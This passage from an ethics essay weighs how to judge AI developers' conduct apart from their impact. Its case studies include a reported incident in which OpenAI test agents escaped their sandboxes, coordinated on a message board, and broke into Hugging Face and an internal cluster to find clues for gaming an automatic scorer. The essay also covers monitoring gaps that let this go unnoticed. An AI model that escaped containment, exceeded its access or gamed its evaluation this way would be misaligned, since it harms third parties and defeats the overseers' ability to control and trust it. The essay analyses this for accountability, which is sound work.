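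This may not be a mistake. Edouard Machery suggests in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* (2008) that people see the harm as something the chairman knowingly puts up with to get his profit, whereas nobody has to put up with a benefit. Hurka's vices of indifference suggest another defence. Not caring about a harm you are about to cause is a serious fault, but not caring about a benefit only means you get no credit for it.

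If either defence is right, the asymmetry gives us another reason to judge conduct separately from impact. An impact assessment counts foreseen side effects equally whether they are good or bad. Suppose a developer releases a model only to make money, knowing that it will help both doctors and fraudsters, and caring about neither. The developer might do more good than harm, and still deserve blame for helping the fraudsters and no praise for helping the doctors.

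### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves) could find and exploit security flaws. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep them away from one another and the internet. Some of the agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems and downloaded private data, including four code repositories.

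Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt found that roughly 1,200 AI agents had exchanged messages on an improvised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete properly. They were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer, and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the scorer worked.

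Anyone judging OpenAI should try to look at each of its decisions without thinking about what came next. The table is based on the account in OpenAI's technical report. Artifactory is the service the AI agents could use to install software.

| Date in 2026 | What the AI agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team saw messages between agents and forbidden internet access |
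| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory | Staff traced an alert to ExploitGym, and advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | Staff found the administrator-level intrusion, took the service offline and began closing the known holes |
| 7–9 July | Reached the internet again by new routes | OpenAI had restarted the tests on 7 July |
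| 10–13 July | Found Hugging Face passwords and broke in | OpenAI didn't notice |
| 19–20 July | Gained control of an OpenAI research cluster | An alert led staff to the break-in, four days after Hugging Face had announced it |

OpenAI could not have foreseen the exact route the AI agents took, since they used flaws that nobody had discovered. But people can be negligent without foreseeing exactly how harm will happen. In a 1963 case, post office workers in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, which caused an unexpected explosion, and he was badly burned. The House of Lords held the post office liable because burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps where children could play with them. By 7 July OpenAI similarly had good reason to expect another escape.

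OpenAI concedes that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have prompted a faster response. This is too generous to the company, because on 27 June its staff already knew that the AI agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. Stopping the test would have lost some research time, while continuing risked letting skilled attackers reach somebody else's computers. The staff could reasonably say that alerts are common and that this activity was inside OpenAI's own network. That defence is much weaker for the decision to restart on 7 July, after an administrator-level intrusion.

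OpenAI also says that the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. This may excuse those leaders, but it does less to excuse the company, because one of its teams had seen the messages in May and other staff had linked them to ExploitGym in June. A company that passed Mukherji's test would have made sure that warnings reached the people deciding whether to restart.

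OpenAI took precautions before the outage by using sandboxes, blocking direct internet access and monitoring its network. Afterward, it removed the shared password that the AI agents had exploited. But it deliberately ran the test without some of the safeguards in its public products, because it wanted to measure the models' full capabilities. That is a sensible reason to remove a filter that refuses dangerous requests, but not to go without a second model that watches for dangerous actions and alerts a person. OpenAI later ran its own review system on records of the incident and found that the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record it tried.

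OpenAI was also lucky. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it calls the incident a "warning shot". Its AI agents had extensive control over another company's servers, but used it mostly to look for clues about a test. If the same lapses had let out AI agents with a more destructive goal, the damage could have been far worse. Judging OpenAI only by the harm done might therefore be too lenient.

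The California Attorney General alleges in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and that OpenAI put rapid development ahead of safety. The state says OpenAI has admitted that it lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing, and accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation. No court has ruled on these allegations yet.

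In The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit seems to single the company out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab". This claim has some support. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has reported AI agents escaping from sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR has documented dozens of incidents across all the major companies.

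The reply makes a good point about evidence. If 80 per cent of careful developers and 90 per cent of careless ones would have such an incident, having one lowers the probability that a developer is careful only from 0.5 to 0.47. Even the figure of 80 incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran. But the reply doesn't answer the specific criticisms of what OpenAI did on 27 June and 7 July, which could be right even if every other developer was behaving just as badly.

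OpenAI can fairly complain about a different kind of unequal treatment. Outsiders know what its staff decided on 27 June because the break-in led the company to investigate and publish. A rival might have ignored the same warnings, had no break-in and never told anyone. If critics judged OpenAI more harshly than that rival because only OpenAI's decisions are public, they would be punishing it for its bad luck and its openness.

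Much is still unknown. OpenAI set the scope of the outside investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July and relied almost entirely on records from 7 July onwards. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how well the safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, or how OpenAI handled its own inquiry. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. Most importantly, nobody outside OpenAI can yet say who at the company heard about the May warnings, or whether anyone argued for stopping the test and was overruled.

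### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war in Iran in 2026, a missile strike on a school in Minab killed about 120 girls. The Washington Post then reported a possible link to Anthropic's Claude, which was part of the Pentagon's targeting platform. In June Dario Amodei said he didn't know what role Claude had played, as Alina Maria Stan reported in *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026).

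Krishan's *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (2026) reports that Amodei also told Bloomberg such a use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision. Anthropic had refused to give up those red lines when the Pentagon threatened it.

Amodei may be right that Anthropic kept its rule, but this doesn't show that Anthropic took enough care. A rule against fully autonomous weapons limits which uses the company will allow, but doesn't ensure that the allowed uses are safe. Similarly, a chemist who refuses to sell poison to anyone without a licence may still be careless about what licensed customers do with it.

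Anthropic could not have foreseen this particular strike, but it could have foreseen that a military using Claude to help choose targets would sometimes hit the wrong people, because armies did that long before AI. It also knew that its models make mistakes, since that was part of its own argument against autonomous weapons.

The known precaution is that a human makes the decision. How much protection this gives depends on the time and evidence that person has. An officer with an hour and independent photographs of a building may catch the model's mistake, while one approving hundreds of suggestions a day may simply trust the model. If Anthropic asked how the Pentagon would check the model's suggestions, and accepted the answer for good reasons, it took much more care than if it only required a human to approve them.

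Amodei's ignorance may be excusable, because armed forces keep their operations secret and a supplier usually can't demand to know how they chose a target. But Anthropic agreed to supply a system for lethal work, and could have foreseen that the company might be unable to find out when something went wrong. A critic can argue that a careful company would have made some form of incident reporting a condition of the sale. Anthropic could answer that no military would accept this, and that a less careful supplier would have taken its place. That answer is about impact, and would need evidence about what that supplier would have done.

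To establish whether Claude contributed to the deaths, an investigator would need to know whether it suggested the school as a target or processed information that led someone else to choose it. The investigator would also need to know whether the mistake came from the model, old data or a person. Anthropic owes the families nothing on Claude's account if Claude had nothing to do with the strike, but it may owe them a great deal if Claude suggested the target.

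Yet in either case Anthropic supplied the same model on the same terms, knowing the same things. The strike is also weak evidence of how careful the company was, since even a careful supplier's model could be in use when an army makes a terrible mistake. The terms of the contract, and any questions Anthropic asked before signing it, would be much better evidence of its conduct than the cause of the strike.

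## Is the decision to build at all part of a developer's conduct?

Anthropic could defend its work for the Pentagon by saying that a less careful supplier would otherwise have done it. AI developers give much the same answer when people ask why they build the technology at all. If the answer is good, a company may be acting responsibly by taking part in something dangerous, but if it is bad, judging the company by how carefully it tests its models overlooks the wrong it does by building them.

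Critics who think it is bad can argue against separate conduct ratings as follows:

1. A judgment of a developer's conduct should cover its most important choices, in light of what it knew or should have known.
2. Starting to build the most capable AI models, and continuing to build them, are choices.
3. Developers could foresee when they made these choices that the result might be a catastrophe.
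4. These choices matter more than any choice about how carefully to build.
5. So a conduct rating that leaves them out omits the most important part of a developer's conduct.

Anyone who accepts the first four statements has to accept the fifth. None of the four is obviously false, but each needs some qualification.

### Starting and continuing

A rating can cover only part of what a company does. People understand that a restaurant's top hygiene score doesn't mean the town needed another restaurant, and a grade for an AI company's safety testing would be just as clear. But calling a company "responsible" sounds like a judgment of everything important it does, so a rater who uses that word can't easily claim that the decision to build was outside the rating's scope.

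The second statement conflates the choices of different agents. A company can't choose to be founded before it exists. The people who left OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021 made that choice, so the praise or blame for it belongs to them. The company itself chooses whether to continue, and it faces that choice again whenever it considers training a more capable model.

Developers can't claim that they have no choice about whether to build. As Huamani and Chan note in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), the leading companies could in theory slow down at any time. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. Closing a company down is harder. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, Microsoft offered jobs to the staff, so the work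 might have moved there. But a developer could stop training new models without closing down, for example by selling the models it already has or studying the safety of other companies' models.

Several founders described the danger before or soon after they began. DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg said in 2011 that AI was his number one risk for the century. Altman wrote in February 2015, months before OpenAI started, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Mistral's leaders play such risks down, but it would be perverse to excuse them for that and blame Anthropic for its candour. By July 2026 the warnings were hard to miss, because senior scientists at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind had signed the employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes "a real risk" that AI development will accelerate beyond human control.

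Developers could also foresee benefits. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease for which doctors found a cure a few years later. If Amodei is right about the cures, refusing to build would also lead to deaths, and a fair judge has to count those deaths.

The decision to build may matter more or less than the care a developer takes, depending on what would have happened if it had not built. Suppose careful testing lowers the chance that the developer's own model causes a catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, but joining the race raises the chance that anyone's model causes one from 10 per cent to 14 per cent. Joining then affects the risk four times as much as testing does. But if a less careful company would have taken the developer's place, joining may add nothing to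 the total risk, or even reduce it.

### "Someone else would build it"

Amodei's essay contains a short version of this defence. He writes that refusing to build AI would either deprive humanity of its benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but that rushing would be reckless. Anthropic therefore looked for a "middle way", which was to build carefully, succeed commercially and make safety something companies compete on.

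He returned to the subject in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), where he recalls the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He argues that building AI is unlike rolling dice because the people who build it can change the odds of disaster, so it matters how they build it as well as whether they do.

Founders of other companies have reasoned the same way. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They started OpenAI that December. In 2023 Musk said he would pause the development of superintelligence if he could, but that a pause didn't seem realistic, so he was starting xAI.

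The two halves of the defence partly undermine each other. If somebody else will build the technology anyway, humanity will get most of the cures without Anthropic. Anthropic can take full credit for the cures only if nobody else would build it, and then it can't say that the danger was coming regardless. A developer can still claim some of each, for instance by arguing that a dictatorship would build the same models and share fewer of the benefits.

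Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, denies that anything about the future of AI is inevitable. He argues that new technologies develop where there is money to be made, and that regulation changes where that is. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks the AI race is unavoidable, but a weaker one to a company deciding what to do this year, before any such regulation exists.

### Does it matter who does it?

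The philosopher Bernard Williams invented a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, could have a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but an older colleague tells him that the research will continue whatever he does, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue it with much more zeal. If only results matter, George should take the job.

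Williams thought George would be right to refuse. On his view, each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, rather than for what other people do. He thought a theory attacks George's integrity if it requires him to drop his deepest convictions whenever someone else's plans make that useful. But he didn't think this consideration was always decisive. In a companion case, a traveller called Jim can save 19 captives by shooting a twentieth himself, and Williams thought Jim probably should.

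George's position differs from an AI developer's in two ways. He would fill an existing job, whereas the founders of a new company add another laboratory. He would also do good by working slowly, which Anthropic can't do because its plan for influencing the industry requires its models to be among the best. Karpf points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race. Since Anthropic is hardly less zealous than its replacement would be, it has to defend itself by arguing that it is more careful.

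The point about integrity also depends on what a person believes. Amodei doesn't oppose AI as George opposes nerve gas, so building it doesn't betray his convictions. The point applies more strongly to an employee who thinks nobody should be building superintelligence yet, but helps build it because somebody else would take the job.

Jonathan Glover was more sympathetic to consequentialism. In his 1975 paper "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It", he was willing to accept this excuse where it is true, but he thought people often accept it too easily. He imagined 100 armed bandits raiding a village and each stealing one villager's lunch of 100 beans. On their next raid, each bandit takes a single bean from every bowl. The villagers go just as hungry, but each bandit can now say that he made no noticeable difference to anyone. Glover replied that each has caused a hundredth of the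 total harm. Developers would repeat the bandits' mistake if each said that one more company hardly changes the pace of the race.

Glover's bean example doesn't refute a developer who says that another company would take its place. If another bandit had been waiting to eat any leftover beans, a bandit who stayed at home would have saved the villagers nothing. In such cases, Glover recommends looking for side effects. A refusal might encourage others to refuse, and taking part might make the activity look respectable. Elmore accuses Anthropic of the latter.

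Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people can share responsibility for a harm even if their own actions made no difference to it. More than a thousand Allied aircraft bombed Dresden in February 1945, and the city would have burned without any particular one of them. Kutz still holds the crews accountable, because each member knowingly took part in a joint project. This reasoning fits the staff of a single AI developer well but fits rival developers badly, because they are trying to beat one another and have no common plan. Kutz thinks people can also be accountable for harms that nobody organises, such as pollution, but on weaker grounds.

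Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin treat complicity as a matter of degree in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). How complicit people are depends partly on how bad the main wrong is, how much they know about it, and how important their contribution is or might have been. Lepora and Goodin think complicity is sometimes justified. After the Rwandan genocide in 1994, aid organisations fed refugees in camps that the killers largely controlled, and some of the aid strengthened the killers. Some organisations left and others stayed. Those that stayed may have been right to do so, but they were still contributing to something terrible and needed a good enough reason.

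This is probably the best model for a developer that believes the race is dangerous. Someone judging the company can accept that it had good reason to join and still expect it to keep checking whether it is making the race safer, and to leave if it isn't. But unlike the aid workers, who weren't going to get rich from the camps, a developer's founders may make billions if they conclude that they should carry on. That is a reason for outsiders to examine their conclusion more strictly, though it doesn't make the conclusion false.

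### What if everyone reasons this way?

Suppose one careless company would take ten years to build superintelligence. Five careful groups each consider competing with it. Each calculates that its entry would bring the date forward by eight months, and decides that having a careful company in the lead is worth the lost time. All five enter, and together they bring the date forward by 40 months, although only one of them can lead.

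Each group may have calculated correctly and still made a mistake, because it treated the other groups' choices as fixed when those groups were reasoning the same way. The industry's history looks somewhat like this. Altman and Musk wanted an alternative to Google, Anthropic's founders wanted one to OpenAI, and Musk later wanted another. Each new company gave the next founders another competitor to worry about.

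The problem gets worse if some groups misjudge themselves. If ten groups independently consider building, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it should, the chance that at least one will make that mistake is 65 per cent. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and two colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. They recommend that anyone in this position be more reluctant to act than their own estimate suggests, because the group that goes ahead is likely to be the most optimistic.

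Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and the Future of Life Institute and led Anthropic's first large funding round, has partly conceded the argument. He thinks critics are wrong to assume that AI would have arrived much later without his money, because prominent founders have no trouble raising funds. But he accepts that the criticism is fair under functional decision theory, which holds that people should choose as if they were also settling the choices of everyone who reasons the same way.

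Tallinn's policy has been, roughly, to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safe. He says he is open to improving the policy, but that any replacement has to account for how much his giving depends on his wealth, and that the world needs his giving most if AI advances quickly. He also doesn't find it obvious that the world would be better if he had refused to invest. So he has conceded that one way of reasoning counts against him, but not that his investment did harm.

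Wei Dai, a computer scientist whose ideas helped inspire functional decision theory, turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic because he didn't want to signal approval of its plans or become biased in its favour. He doubts that the theory applies here, because people differ so much in their values and attitudes to risk that one person's choice probably determines almost nobody else's.

Dai's doubts weaken Tallinn's concession, but most of the argument does not depend on any unusual decision theory. People copy one another, and investors notice who else has invested. If a founder can foresee that starting one careful company will prompt others to start more, the founder has to count those companies among the expected effects of the choice.

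### The conditional offers to pause

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. More than 70,000 people have signed it. According to the institute's press release, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the ban should stay until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support.

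Developers began to offer something weaker in 2026. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that the world should have the option to slow or pause the most advanced AI development. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers did too and each could verify that the rest had stopped. It added that one company could pause immediately, but that this would accomplish "much less" because it would only change which company was in front.

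The employees' letter followed in July. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, but doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this is one reason so many people could sign. He reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. OpenAI said AI development may at some point accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. By an informal count, 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's employees signed, as did 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of those at Google and Google DeepMind.

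Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) that the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another on 12 September, the day Amodei's first essay appeared. Their chief executives still disagree about who should be able to enforce it. According to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, Amodei wants a federal agency that can block a release. Hassabis prefers a body that the industry funds and the government oversees, starting with voluntary reviews. Altman wants an international forum that uses access to models and markets as leverage.

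Anthropic has since taken some steps alone. At the end of November it announced measures including a 14-day wait before it uses new models to help build their successors. But on 6 December Amodei said that the American industry should pause only as part of a global pause that includes China (Reuters, *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does*, 2026). He called the chances of China joining "very low" but thought it worth trying, and estimated that a global pause would give safety researchers at least another year or two.

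These positions depend on different people. The 2025 signatories would lift a ban once scientists agreed and the public consented. Anthropic would pause once its rivals did, and Amodei's latest version also requires the Chinese government to take part. The older pledges to pause, which several developers have since weakened, depended mainly on whether a company's own safeguards were good enough, a condition it can meet or fail by itself. Under the new offers, a company can sincerely support a pause for years without ever having to begin one.

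The 2025 statement calls for a legal prohibition that would bind every company, so it doesn't require any one of them to stop alone either. A developer could support the prohibition and keep building until it became law, much as people can campaign for higher taxes without voluntarily paying more. But the signatories' reasons suggest a harsher judgment of that developer. Anyone who thinks building superintelligence without public consent is wrong has no obvious reason to think it becomes acceptable when a rival is doing it.

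### Is "only if all stop" an excuse?

A simplified example shows when the condition makes sense. Two developers must each decide whether to continue. The chance of a catastrophe is 20 per cent if both continue, 18 per cent if only one does, and 5 per cent if both stop. Each developer values racing alone at 10 points, sharing the race at 5, and a catastrophe at minus 100. The table gives each developer's expected score.

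| | Rival continues | Rival stops |
|---|---|---|
| Developer continues | 5 − 20 = −15 | 10 − 18 = −8 |
| Developer stops | 0 − 18 = −18 | 0 − 5 = −5 |

This developer does better to continue if its rival continues, and to stop if its rival stops. "Only if all stop" is therefore the right policy for it, and it would stop as promised if it could be sure that its rival would too.

Now suppose the developer counts a catastrophe as a loss of only 50. If the rival continues, the developer scores −5 by continuing and −9 by stopping. If the rival stops, it scores 1 by continuing and −2.5 by stopping. It therefore does better to continue whatever the rival does, even though two such developers would both be better off if both stopped. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios compared the developers' situation to one. A company in this position might also say "only if all stop", but it would be tempted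 to cheat by continuing once the others had stopped.

The two companies face the same dangers and make the same offer. They differ in how much they care about the catastrophe, which is a difference in character. Outsiders can't see this difference in the offer, but they might see it in what each company does to bring about an agreement. A sincere company would help build ways to verify the agreement, support rules that bind itself, and say precisely what would make it stop.

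By this test the evidence on Anthropic is mixed. It has promised to work on methods of verification, and Amodei's proposed agency could block Anthropic's own releases. But Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed to sell shares only days before its June proposal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, takes the later public filing to mean that Anthropic's core plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve it. On that reading, investors are paying for work that a pause would delay. OpenAI has made some sacrifice by putting off its own share offering this year while it continues its safety work, according to Huamani and Chan. But it hasn't said how fast AI would have to advance before it thought a slower pace necessary.

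The condition also depends on the factual claim that stopping alone would achieve little. If the first developer could cut the chance of a catastrophe from 20 to 12 per cent by stopping alone, it would score −12 by stopping and −15 by continuing, so it should stop whatever its rival did. Anthropic reasonably argues that a lone pause would mostly help less careful companies catch up, but it considers only how a pause changes who is in front. A leading company that stopped, explained why and published its evidence might also change what governments are willing to do.

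Even if the factual claim is right, other people's behaviour doesn't excuse everything. We usually let people wait for others before they make a sacrifice for the common good, but not before they stop endangering bystanders. A fisherman who wants quotas can reasonably keep fishing until everyone has to obey them, because if he stopped alone, others would catch the fish he left. But a factory owner who wants a ban on dumping poison can't reasonably keep dumping it until the ban arrives, even if the neighbouring factories would poison the river anyway.

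Developers compare themselves to the fisherman, but Soares puts them closer to the factory owner. In comments that Mowshowitz reproduces, he says experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2 to 20 per cent or above 90 per cent. If they disagreed like that about a bridge, he argues, it would be closed immediately. Nobody would let the engineers keep it open because a rival firm was about to open a worse one. His comparison is strongest for superintelligence and much weaker for today's models, which people already use with only limited harm. On this view, "only if all stop" could be a sound reason to keep selling current models but a poor one to pursue recursive self-improvement.

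### Judging the choice on the evidence

The argument from the choice to build therefore shows that a rating of a developer's conduct as a whole has to include that choice. Conduct and impact are still different things, because we can judge the choice by what the developer had reason to expect, including how its rivals would probably react, without knowing how they did react.

The answer may also change over time. When Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, few companies were training very large language models, and ChatGPT didn't exist. Several of the founders had led the work on GPT-3, which showed how much more capable models became when they were made larger. The claim that somebody else would build the technology just as soon was weaker then than it is now, when Chinese developers are only months behind the leaders. Someone could therefore blame the founders for starting but accept the company's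 reasons for continuing, although the founders have less right to use the race as an excuse because they helped to start it.

Suppose Anthropic's founders had good evidence in 2021 that a careful competitor would make other AI companies more careful, but those companies only sped up. In that case, founding Anthropic was justified even though it did harm. If the founders had little more than a hope, and it came true, they were reckless even though they did good. Their letters, forecasts and answers to early critics could show whether they were justified or reckless, but not whether the world is better off, because that depends on what the rest of the industry would have done without them.

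## How would one find out whether a developer's existence helps or hurts?

Whether or not Anthropic's founders had good reason to start the company in 2021, it has changed the world since then. To estimate whether the change was for the better, an impact assessment compares the expected value of two courses of events, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability:

impact = expected value with the developer − expected value on the baseline.

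Nobody can observe the baseline. An assessor has to imagine it, and must first choose which alternative to imagine.

### Three baselines

The baseline might be a world in which nobody founded the developer, one in which it closes today, or one in which it is slightly smaller. The first is useful to a historian studying the founding, and the second to a government that could close the company. The third is useful to an investor considering a small investment, who needs to know what difference a slightly larger company would make.

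The effect of a developer never having existed can be very different from the effect of closing it now, as OpenAI's case suggests. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of the company, reports that other companies and investors didn't put unlimited sums into ever-larger language models until ChatGPT had succeeded. If that is right, AI in a world without OpenAI might be years behind where it is now. But closing OpenAI today wouldn't set AI back by those years, because Google, Anthropic and several Chinese developers now know how to build such models.

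OpenAI's customers would also find replacements quickly. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, studied an online marketplace for AI models. When the selection of models changed, about a third of the eventual shift in customers happened within three weeks and two thirds within about two months. Customers on this marketplace can switch by editing one line of text, so others would probably take longer.

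The choice of baseline can change the answer from "helps" to "hurts". The table gives made-up figures for how many percentage points Corvane, the invented careful developer, adds to the chance of a catastrophe compared with each baseline on the left.

| Baseline | From racing | From safety work | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody founded Corvane | +1 | −1.5 | −0.5 (helps) |
| Corvane closes today | +0.8 | −0.3 | +0.5 (hurts) |
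| Corvane has 1 per cent less computing power | +0.001 | −0.003 | −0.002 (helps) |

In its early years Corvane published safety methods that its rivals still use and would keep using if it closed. From now on its main effect will be to put pressure on those rivals, so closing it would reduce the danger. Taking away 1 per cent of its computing power would hardly relieve that pressure but would prevent a few safety experiments. It could therefore be true that founding Corvane was good for the world, that closing it now would also be good, and that shrinking it slightly would be a mistake.

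### An illustrative calculation

Suppose the chance of a catastrophe would have been 10 per cent if nobody had founded Corvane. Corvane speeds up the race, which adds 1 percentage point, and improves safety practice across the industry, which takes away 1.5. The chance falls to 9.5 per cent. If a catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people, Corvane has saved 40 million lives on average.

If the effect on safety practice is half as large, at 0.75 points, the chance of a catastrophe becomes 10.25 per cent, and Corvane's existence leads to 20 million more deaths on average. Two people who agree about everything else could therefore disagree about whether Corvane should exist, because one thinks its rivals learned twice as much from it as the other does.

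This calculation leaves out ordinary benefits such as cures. About 60 million people die each year. If Corvane brought forward by one month medical advances that would prevent a tenth of those deaths, it would save about 500,000 people, a fortieth of the 20 million. That benefit would outweigh the extra danger only if Corvane raised the chance of a catastrophe by less than about 0.006 percentage points.

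People who take the danger seriously therefore argue mostly about the AI race and about safety practice. Anyone who thinks the danger is negligible, as Mistral's leaders seem to, will judge the same developer mainly by what its models do for customers.

### The channels of influence

A developer can affect the world in at least six ways, and each calls for different evidence.

| Channel | What an assessor could measure | Main difficulty |
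|---|---|---|
| Speed of the race | Whether rivals launch or spend sooner after its releases | Rivals also react to one another and to cheaper chips |
| Rivals' safety practice | Whether rivals adopt or drop a safeguard after it does | Governments may have influenced all of them |
| Safety research | Which of its methods other developers use | The same methods can make models easier to sell |
| Law | Changes to bills that legislators trace to its lobbying | Most lobbying is private |
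| Staff and money | Where its employees and investors came from | Nobody knows what they would have done instead |
| Direct harms and benefits | Accidents, crimes, cures and time saved | Customers might have used a rival's model |

Direct effects are the easiest to count. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. The company restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders repair their systems. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that the participating firms discovered and disclosed many more flaws than before.

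Some of those flaws might have come to light anyway. The study therefore also followed 7,237 outside researchers, to see whether those who had worked on the participating firms' software moved to other software or gave up. It could compare them with people who looked for flaws in Chinese software, since Chinese firms can't use Anthropic's models. Most of the other channels have no such comparison group. Even here, an assessor would have to estimate how soon another developer would have built a similar model and what that developer would have done with it.

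### Do developers change one another's behaviour?

Developers take one another's customers. Zhang and colleagues found that a leading model loses half its share of the marketplace's revenue within 12 weeks of its launch period. Newer models from rival companies take about four fifths of the share it loses in its first year. Every developer therefore has a strong reason to keep releasing better models. But this doesn't show that any particular release made a rival work faster, and releases come so close together that the researchers could not separate their effects.

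Individual episodes offer suggestive evidence. According to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5 a few days after the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Google also introduced new models. Some commentators suspect that American developers keep finished models in reserve for such moments, though no public evidence confirms it. If they do, Moonshot changed when the models were released, perhaps without affecting when they were built.

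*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) describes a clearer case, in which OpenAI reported that it began a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Ding is more cautious about Anthropic's Mythos announcement. OpenAI expanded a cybersecurity programme of its own shortly afterwards, but public records can't establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

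Researchers can vary the conditions of a race more easily in a laboratory than among real developers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind were more likely to choose unsafe development, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. If executives behave similarly, a careful developer that takes the lead could make its rivals less careful. But executives have boards, lawyers and far more to lose, so the experiment is better evidence that the effect exists than of its size.

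Anthropic plausibly improved its rivals' safety practice. It published its first safety framework in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind did so in May 2024. However, METR was promoting such frameworks at the same time, and the British government had asked leading companies for their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Sixteen companies then promised at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks. Anthropic may have made such frameworks look practical, but OpenAI and Google might have published something similar anyway.

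A developer can also publish a framework without adopting its rivals' best safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Anthropic at 49 per cent on governance, OpenAI at 35 and Amazon at 21. It concluded that the frameworks as a whole could improve substantially if companies adopted one another's best practices, so there was much they had not yet copied. The study also warned that written commitments may not become practice, so even a perfect copy of a framework might prevent no accidents.

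Rivals can weaken a developer's practice too. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, Axios' *AI+* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if a competitor had released a comparable or better model. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already tied some of their safeguards to what rivals did. An assessor who credits Anthropic with the spread of frameworks in 2023 should also ask whether its later retreat made it easier for others to retreat further.

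### What a third competitor might add

When data are scarce, a mathematical model can at least show the conditions under which a developer would help. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. A faster laboratory has a better chance of winning the market, but a catastrophe caused by any laboratory ruins them all. Each laboratory therefore gains the advantage of its own speed but bears only part of the danger it creates.

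In Gan's model, the chance of a catastrophe is 53 per cent when two laboratories race and 75 per cent when three do. Gan took the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose other settings to fit it, so neither figure is a forecast. Gan also reports results for a version in which the chance with three laboratories is 25 per cent.

The comparison supports the critics, since the third competitor raises the chance of a catastrophe by 22 percentage points. But all the laboratories in the model are identical, so the newcomer can't be more careful than the others. In another of Gan's results, the chance of a catastrophe falls to about 54 per cent if all three use 25 per cent of their computing power for safety instead of 5 per cent, even though they also race faster. This suggests that, in this model, a third laboratory would roughly make up for its own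 entry if it made that change and persuaded both rivals to do the same. No developer is known to have had so large an effect on its rivals.

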